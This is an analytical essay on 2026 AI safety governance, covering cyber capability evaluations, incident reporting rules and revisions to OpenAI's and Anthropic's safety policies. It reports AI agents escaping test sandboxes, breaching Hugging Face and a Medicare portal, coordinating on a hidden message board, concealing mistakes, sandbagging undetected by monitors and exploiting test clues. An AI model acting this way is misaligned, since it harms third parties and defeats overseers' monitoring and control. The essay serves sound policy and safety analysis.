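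On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the five hours in the headline was presumably its fastest. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, had needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) notes that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer."

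Several test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security patches from September onward. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Other conditions probably made the task harder, since the models had no human help and the network had none of the old, neglected systems through which attackers often get into real companies.

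Zero Energy therefore does not show that Astra could break into a well-run bank with staff on duty. But the models, given a high-level goal, devised their own attacks on a hardened target, which is close to the second half of OpenAI's Critical definition. The speed of progress also matters when designing a threshold. Less than eight months after a model first beat the weak network, another could reliably beat the strongest network for less than the price of a phone.

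### How the tests fall short

Models saturate a test when they score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, even on the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. Astra may have relied partly on memory. On one task, it failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was given, recalled a different flaw from 2024 and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a version using 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two scores may not be directly comparable, because the original test gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds.

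A saturated test can still be good evidence that a model has crossed a lower threshold. OpenAI was already treating its models as High capability when it retired the capture-the-flag test they had mastered. The difficulty is having a harder test ready for the next threshold. AISI had a harder test, Zero Energy, but now needs another.

Choosing which test should serve as the warning is also hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down the FrontierCyber results by difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so a company that waited for success on Medium challenges before preparing for Hard ones might get no warning.

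**Weak elicitation.** Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Token limits also affect measured ability. AISI's published trend in cyber ability assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. A tester who applied AISI's limit would have stopped a typical run about 3% of the way through and recorded a failure.

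The number of attempts has a similar effect. If a model can break into a certain network 5% of the time, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing them all fail, and might conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker could spend $16,800 on 100 attempts at $168 each and would almost certainly succeed at least once.

A model that can tell when it is being tested may hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and found that it could do so without its monitors noticing. Because Astra was following instructions, this is evidence that it can sandbag, but not that it is inclined to deceive. Under OpenAI's framework, testers are to find a method that overcomes sandbagging, or else assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

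Models also pick up clues that testers leave by accident. In one biology test, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some trial versions of Astra inferred that only one would from a setting in the test environment with "single_true" in its name. OpenAI has retired that test.

When a model detects that it is being tested, tests of behavior lose more reliability than tests of ability, because good behavior is easier to fake. A model can't fake a working browser exploit, so producing one is still convincing evidence of ability. OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly with trials that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the trials and Astra in none. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed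 failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should take the model's awareness of tests into account.

**Capabilities can grow substantially between scheduled tests.** In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Under the growth formula in the first section, task length would grow 1.7-fold over a six-month testing interval at the older rate and 2.4-fold at the newer one. Companies also test major models before release, so the interval matters most for models in internal use and for unannounced updates. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name but noticeably different results, though ten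 attempts each are too few to measure the difference precisely.

Outside testing can also stop altogether. In August AISI reported that its own test agents had taken unauthorized action against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that most testing could resume that week. Astra's public release came during the pause, and AISI published its Zero Energy results for the model almost three months after customers gained access.

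OpenAI chooses most of the tests, sets the marks, runs the evaluations and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also has an incentive not to declare a crossing, because doing so is expensive. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements, which a rival that looked less closely would have avoided. Without being dishonest, a company can leave a crossing undeclared by testing with a small budget or by reading "many hardened systems" strictly.

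OpenAI did declare a crossing, although it could have cited Irregular's results as a reason not to. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company informed the White House voluntarily. This is evidence against the most cynical view of company thresholds, but it is a single case in unusual circumstances. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, so the company was already under scrutiny. Announcing that a model may be too good at hacking also advertises the model. A better test of the incentive would be whether a company declares a crossing when no incident has drawn attention to it and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

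### Acting on "cannot rule out"

These weaknesses are a good reason for what OpenAI did on August 7. If tests can easily miss an ability, a company that waits for proof will usually act too late. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets," and the stricter controls were already taking effect during that time. If Astra had turned out to be only High, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks of work on one model, which is small compared with the harm the framework describes. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, said he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution." OpenAI had taken a similar approach in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology.

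This precaution becomes less useful if companies can never rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Every new model would then get the same safeguards, whatever its test results. Anthropic's sabotage reports already work this way, since they are required for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. That is reasonable for a report, which takes only analysis and writing, but harder to justify for monitoring that adds a fifth to computing costs, or for restrictions that keep security staff from checking their own systems. Better tests are worth paying for partly because they let a company lift such safeguards when a model doesn't need them.

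OpenAI and Anthropic also handled uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI treated Astra as potentially Critical because it could not show otherwise. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 was below its own threshold, though it found this threshold increasingly difficult to rule out, and it wrote the sabotage report anyway. When the evidence is this uncertain, the result can depend more on a company's default assumption than on any single test score. Policy drafters can set that default in advance by requiring the safeguards whenever the developer cannot show that the model is below the threshold.

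## Incident reports as a source of rule changes

Capability tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. When an AI system does something nobody expected, the people who maintain an oversight rule can learn which of their assumptions was wrong, but only if they hear about the incident and investigate it. If the kitchen firm's agent makes the €700 refund described earlier, the firm must complete five steps before its policy improves.

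| Step | At the kitchen firm | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An accountant notices a refund that no manager approved | The firm checks its refunds only once a quarter |
| Report | The accountant tells the legal team, which owns the policy | The accountant corrects the books and tells nobody |
| Investigate | The IT department traces the refund to the agent | The logs don't connect the refund to an email |
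| Find the failed assumption | The €500 trigger assumed that a draft would mention the sum | The firm treats the refund as a one-off mistake |
| Amend | The legal team moves the limit into the payment system | The next policy review is in January |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions through a shared software service. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios'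 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service without understanding what the message board meant, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By July 8, the day OpenAI recorded the rebuild as complete, the agents were back on the internet.

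Hugging Face announced the intrusion first, on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew then that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. OpenAI connected the breach to its own tests on July 20 and disclosed its role the next day, about eight weeks after the first sightings.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already referred to an incident response plan that covers triage, escalation and investigation. But the plan could work only if the people who saw the first signs recognized them as an incident and the right managers heard about it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

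The investigation went better. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its findings, while METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the models' behavior independently and published their own report. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer. Earlier training had also rewarded some models for similar workarounds.

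### What OpenAI changed first

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 18 it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

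OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not monitored all training and inference (running a trained model) that used tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. At the roughly 20% overhead mentioned earlier, monitoring a test that occupies 1,000 chips would require about 200 more.

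According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may overstate how well the monitor would catch a new kind of misbehavior, because the company used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's detection of this kind.

The company also decided to revise the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had called "a living document" in 2025. The planned revision would bring together the safeguards for training and deployment. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said that a framework to codify such practices was still in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*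 described safeguards for each stage from research to release. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework itself. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would have nearly doubled since the August announcement.

OpenAI was right to change its practice before its framework, since switching on a monitor in an emergency shouldn't wait for a redraft. But until the framework includes the new safeguards, OpenAI can relax them without amending a published rule. Someone also has to redraft the framework, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, though the company disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

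### Does risk begin at release?

The 2025 Preparedness Framework tied many of its safeguards to deployment. OpenAI required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to deploy the model, only at the Critical level. The Frontier Governance Framework similarly covers OpenAI's externally deployed models, and internal models only in some cases. Focusing on deployment was reasonable when an unreleased model could do little besides answer its developers' questions, but a model with tools can affect other people's systems while it is still being tested.

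Testing can be more dangerous than release, because developers reduce safeguards to measure everything a model can do. After the breach, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it. The rate of attempts could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. The public would therefore have received a much safer version of the system than the one inside the company.

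A US bill written that month rested on the same assumption. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on July 23, citing the breach. The bill would require developers to report certain dangerous events, but only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." The breach happened during structured testing, so the reporting duty would not have covered it. The draft was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's announcement, and the sponsors introduced it with the exclusion still in place.

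Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July 30 and September 9. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's models had to defeat a barrier, so stronger barriers would have been the main remedy there. Anthropic's models already had an open connection, so checking the connection before each test would have helped more.

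The Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable."

| Incident | Assumption it exposed | Amendment that would address it |
|---|---|---|
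| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A model needs full safeguards only once customers use it | Monitor internal tests in which models have tools |
| Anthropic's four test incidents | A test described as a simulation is cut off from real systems | Verify the isolation before every test |
| Medicare portal | The organization affected will hear of a breach promptly | Set a separate deadline for telling the victim |

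People can disagree about which assumption failed. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts have argued that basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, blamed a combination of missing controls and models that had improved faster than expected. If weak security was the cause, a conventional list of controls would prevent many similar incidents. If the company misjudged its models, it also needs a better way to decide which of them to restrict.

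### How quickly developers must report

California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, from November 2026. The EU has separate deadlines for general-purpose models, in a code of practice that OpenAI has signed, and for high-risk systems, in Article 73 of the AI Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes the code's deadlines.

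| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | State authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | AI Office and national authorities |
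| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| OpenAI's own procedure | 6 business days for a case ready to disclose, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases | The public |

These deadlines matter less than what counts as an incident and when the clock starts. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach one day after making the connection, well within the 72 hours New York will allow. But if the clock had started with the sightings in late May, a 15-day limit would have expired in mid-June, about a month before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

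However, the late-May sightings of an agent leaving a note for other agents probably would not have counted as an incident under SB 53. Most of the law's incident categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Next Web describes a similar gap in the EU code. OpenAI's agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI treated this as misalignment, like other cases it had shared, rather than as a security incident, and argued that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web responds that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the EU code, but concedes that the incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

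Whether a shorter reporting deadline would have helped in the Medicare breach depends on when OpenAI found out. If its staff knew in June, a 72-hour deadline would have meant the Australian government learned of the breach months earlier. If they discovered it in September, Australia needed better detection.

### Who has to act on a report

None of these rules obliges the body that wrote it to reconsider it after an incident. Article 73 comes closest to requiring a response, giving national authorities seven days to take appropriate measures after a provider reports an incident. Those measures, such as a recall, apply to the product. If the incident shows that Annex III leaves out a dangerous use, the authority can act on that one system, but the annex stays as it is.

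California's emergency office must send the governor and legislature an anonymized, aggregated summary of incidents each year. Legislators may learn from it that incidents are increasing, but might not get enough detail to see which assumption failed. Reports under the EU code go to officials and not to the public, so outside researchers can't easily look for patterns in them.

OpenAI's rules for itself are slightly stronger. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, a serious incident can lead OpenAI to update its published risk assessment of a model. The company also reviews the framework at least once a year, and the factors it considers include "other incidents affecting the industry." OpenAI therefore has to consider incidents, but it could do so nearly a year later and isn't required to change anything in response.

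A duty to respond to incident reports is more realistic than a duty to change the rules after every incident. A legislature can't sensibly promise to amend a law after each one, and a regulator that did so would produce a poor rulebook. In US transport, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply to each recommendation in writing, with reasons for any refusal. An AI regulator under the same duty could reject a recommendation, but it would have to explain why.

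### Why incidents go unreported

FedRAMP found that most of its certified cloud companies rarely reported incidents, and AI developers have stronger reasons to keep quiet. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and 15 states demanded that it preserve evidence. These are legitimate inquiries into a serious breach, but a competitor can see that disclosing a similar incident, which no outsider has noticed, might bring similar legal scrutiny.

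The wiki incident suggests how a report can stall inside a company. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with Hugging Face. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

On September 16 OpenAI announced the disclosure deadlines in the table and disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Models had concealed mistakes, uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, and searched for leaked access keys. Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case and appeal to senior leadership if their managers decide against disclosing it. Fried and Sabin note that security or legal obligations can still delay publication. The procedure is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on.

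Under-reporting also makes companies hard to compare. OpenAI's long list of incidents may mean that its models misbehave more often, or that it looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them. A regulator that treated the number of reports as a measure of danger would penalize the companies that supply the most information.

### Preparing for more than the last failure

Critics of incident-driven rules object that they only prevent the previous accident. OpenAI's first response in July had this problem. The security team closed a known route, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, but the agents soon found other ways to do the same things. The August changes were broader. OpenAI required monitoring whenever a sufficiently capable model trains or is evaluated with tools. This addressed the assumption that internal tests were low-risk, whichever service the agents might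 exploit next.

How long an amendment lasts therefore depends on how generally its drafters describe what went wrong. But a more general amendment is also more burdensome, because it applies to many runs that would have caused no trouble, and it can still miss a different kind of failure. Several of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September involved agents that invented data or posted files publicly. Isolating research systems from the internet, for example, would not stop an agent that has permission to go online from uploading a customer's spreadsheet.

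The objection is strongest for harms so severe that even one occurrence is unacceptable. Regulators can't wait for the first attack before writing a rule against helping someone build a biological weapon, so they have to base it on forecasts and capability tests. Even for such harms, minor incidents can help. The message-board sightings in late May had harmed nobody outside OpenAI, yet acting on them could have prevented the breach in July. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason, whereas most of the AI deadlines above apply only after something serious has happened. A regulator could ask developers for a short monthly list of unauthorized actions by their models, including harmless ones, and keep the 72-hour deadline for emergencies.

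## How AI companies revise their own safety policies

An AI company can rewrite its safety policy within weeks of an incident because it doesn't need a legislature to approve the change. It can drop a burdensome duty just as quickly. Suppose the kitchen firm raises its approval limit from €500 to €1,000 soon after the agent starts making €700 refunds. The amended policy would read the same whether the managers had learned that refunds of this size rarely go wrong or were tired of approving them.

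Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public record of such revisions. No other company had a frontier safety policy when Anthropic published it in September 2023. Eleven others have adopted one since, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. The changes below come mainly from the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

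| Version | In force from | Main change | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Ties further training and release to safety levels | New |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Adds an AI-research threshold, tests half as often, replaces detailed methods with general standards | Mostly loosened |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold, drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
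| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Loosened |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy | Loosened limits, tightened reporting |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Defines the AI-research threshold more precisely, confirms that Anthropic may still pause | Mostly clarified |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
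| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrows the AI-research threshold, lets fewer employees see unredacted reports | Mostly loosened |

The first four versions of Anthropic's safety policy appeared over 20 months, and the latest five took effect within 134 days. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2.

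Some of the larger changes are easy to miss. In version 2.0, Anthropic kept a test for whether a model could replicate and adapt on its own, but passing it no longer triggered stricter safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report, which it was already doing. It also relaxed the rule on who sees the unredacted version, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic says some of the material is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. As a result, fewer employees can spot a misleading redaction.

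### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 dropped that wording.

The commitment always included an exception. Williams and Freund found that in 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government to regulate.

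Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. The current version has four thresholds, including these three:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
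| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, advise policymakers | Show the same for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND Level 4 |
| AI fully automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Log and analyze all critical development work, attempt ambitious security research, test models' alignment | Also show that state-backed users and the company's own staff, up to the chief executive, cannot use the models to cause a catastrophe |

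RAND Level 4 is a security standard meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the rewrite mainly weakened its future duties. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen."

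Anthropic also removed its entry-level AI-research threshold and the requirement to make a written case on misalignment when a model crossed it. Version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold, at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. Some readers wondered whether doubling researchers' productivity would count. Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that it would not, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

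In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of AI training grows 9-fold. Two years' progress in one year would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Since version 3.4, the pace of progress must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the difference.

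In return for the weaker limits, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must approve the report.

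The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, and "not hard commitments." One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic finished this on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself, but the comparison with outside testers made the assessment more than a matter of opinion.

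### The dispute over dropping the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause, so people at the company had a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but says he felt the pressure.

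Karnofsky also thinks safety targets work best when a company can reach them. The ASL-3 standard led busy departments to cooperate on resisting jailbreaks. But the target of protecting model weights from theft by a state within about two years looked impossible to meet without stopping development, so it produced little useful work.

A pause might not have persuaded anyone else to slow down either. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from weapons was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time and fears that a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

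Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, but became more positive. They compare three options: keeping the commitment and pausing, keeping it and using the exception, or dropping it and explaining why. They prefer the last because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a Risk Report that admits a high risk would alarm people less than a pause would. They would have liked more binding duties, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, and worry that other companies will copy the weaker limits without adopting the new reports.

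Other critics see the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Explaining the change honestly does not fully answer this complaint, because someone who joined Anthropic partly because it promised to pause cannot take back the years they worked there.

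In November, the Center for AI Safety organized a broader attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using safety branding to win over investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges." The statement appeared the day before Anthropic's initial public offering and had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. The signatories range from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People who disagree this much about AI can distrust the same company, but their signatures are not evidence about which policy clause was a mistake.

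Anthropic announced and defended the February rewrite in public, so "quietly" describes only some of the changes. Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear risks and a commitment to keep assessing cyber capabilities. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy for these removals.

### Anthropic reaches its new threshold

On November 10, soon after the policy was rewritten, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the AI-research threshold, as Zinner (2026) describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, which the policy allows. Zinner found no separate announcement.

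Under version 2.2, the equivalent threshold would have called for very costly safeguards or a pause. Version 3.4 instead requires Anthropic to carry out the measures in its own plan and submit any significantly redacted Risk Report on such models to outside review. The declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's claim that a company will be more candid when candor doesn't force it to stop. But the prospectus may also explain it, since investors can sue over a misleading one.

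On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The announcement counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never stop without a binding promise. However, withholding a model from customers does not in itself slow AI research inside the company, which is what the threshold measures. Anthropic can also end a voluntary pause without amending its policy.

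### Clauses that depend on competitors

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had actually changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective." The revision added reports on how well safeguards work, but moved persuasion out of the framework and into OpenAI's rules on model behavior and political campaigning.

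Public acknowledgment is the most useful of these conditions, because it at least lets outsiders see whether OpenAI has used the clause. The condition on overall risk is weaker than it looks. If five companies have the same clause and a sixth releases a dangerous model, each of the five could reasonably find that relaxing its own safeguards a little adds almost nothing to the existing risk. If all five relaxed them, the combined increase could be large.

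Anthropic's current clauses instead start from a lower level and add duties under certain conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close to a highly capable model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If every competitor at that level of capability can already make such a case, it must match their efforts or delay. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at no greater cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't have to delay anything.

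A single careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to match the others. If every company adopted the same wording, they might all wait for someone else to act first. Anthropic also judges the evidence about its competitors, and admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies.

Google's latest revision contains no comparable retreat. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, dated April 17, 2026, the fourth edition in 23 months. Google added two tracked capability levels below its critical ones, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. Google also raised the security it recommends at its weapons, cyber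 and manipulation thresholds, partly to guard against insiders. Anthropic, by contrast, had excluded the more sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard a year earlier. However, Google's safeguards at the tracked levels only have to be proportionate, and Google itself decides what is proportionate.

### How can an outsider tell learning from retreat?

A useful test of a policy revision is whether the company would have made the same change if the old duty had been no burden. This is more informative than whether the change loosened or tightened the policy, because a company can have good reason to loosen a rule and can add duties that don't burden it. Anthropic had a good reason to test less often, since the three-month interval produced rushed tests. It probably would have lengthened the interval even if frequent testing had been no burden, because it wanted time to improve its methods.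 By its own account, it dropped the pause because of the harm that pausing alone would do. Anthropic would answer that pausing alone would harm safety as well as its business. That may be right, but it is a judgment about competition and doesn't show that the old safeguards were unnecessary.

Outsiders can't ask this question unless they can see what changed. A redline is a copy of the new text that marks every deletion and insertion. Anthropic has published redlines for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4, but in May its policy page had none for 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest revisions. A redline of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text, so a company could instead list every old duty and state whether it had kept, changed or dropped it. Such a list would have made the missing nuclear and cyber provisions obvious.

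Companies should also give reasons that others could check. Anthropic explained the longer testing interval by citing a problem its testers had experienced. For version 3.3, it said the new weapons threshold would "better track the threat model of concern," but readers can't tell from this whether more or fewer models would now cross it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, so the company already has a regular place for fuller explanations.

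Notice periods would let people object before a change takes effect. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its safety policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without notice. By contrast, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules for customers on October 8 that applied from November 12, giving them 35 days' notice. Anthropic could give the same notice whenever it loosens a safety duty, and still tighten one immediately. The policy would hardly go out of date during the delay. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 22% in 35 days.

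A company that gives notice of a policy change can still ignore every objection. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody outside this structure has to agree. Version 3.2 of the policy gave the trust more power over outside reviews of Risk Reports but did not give it a veto over the policy.

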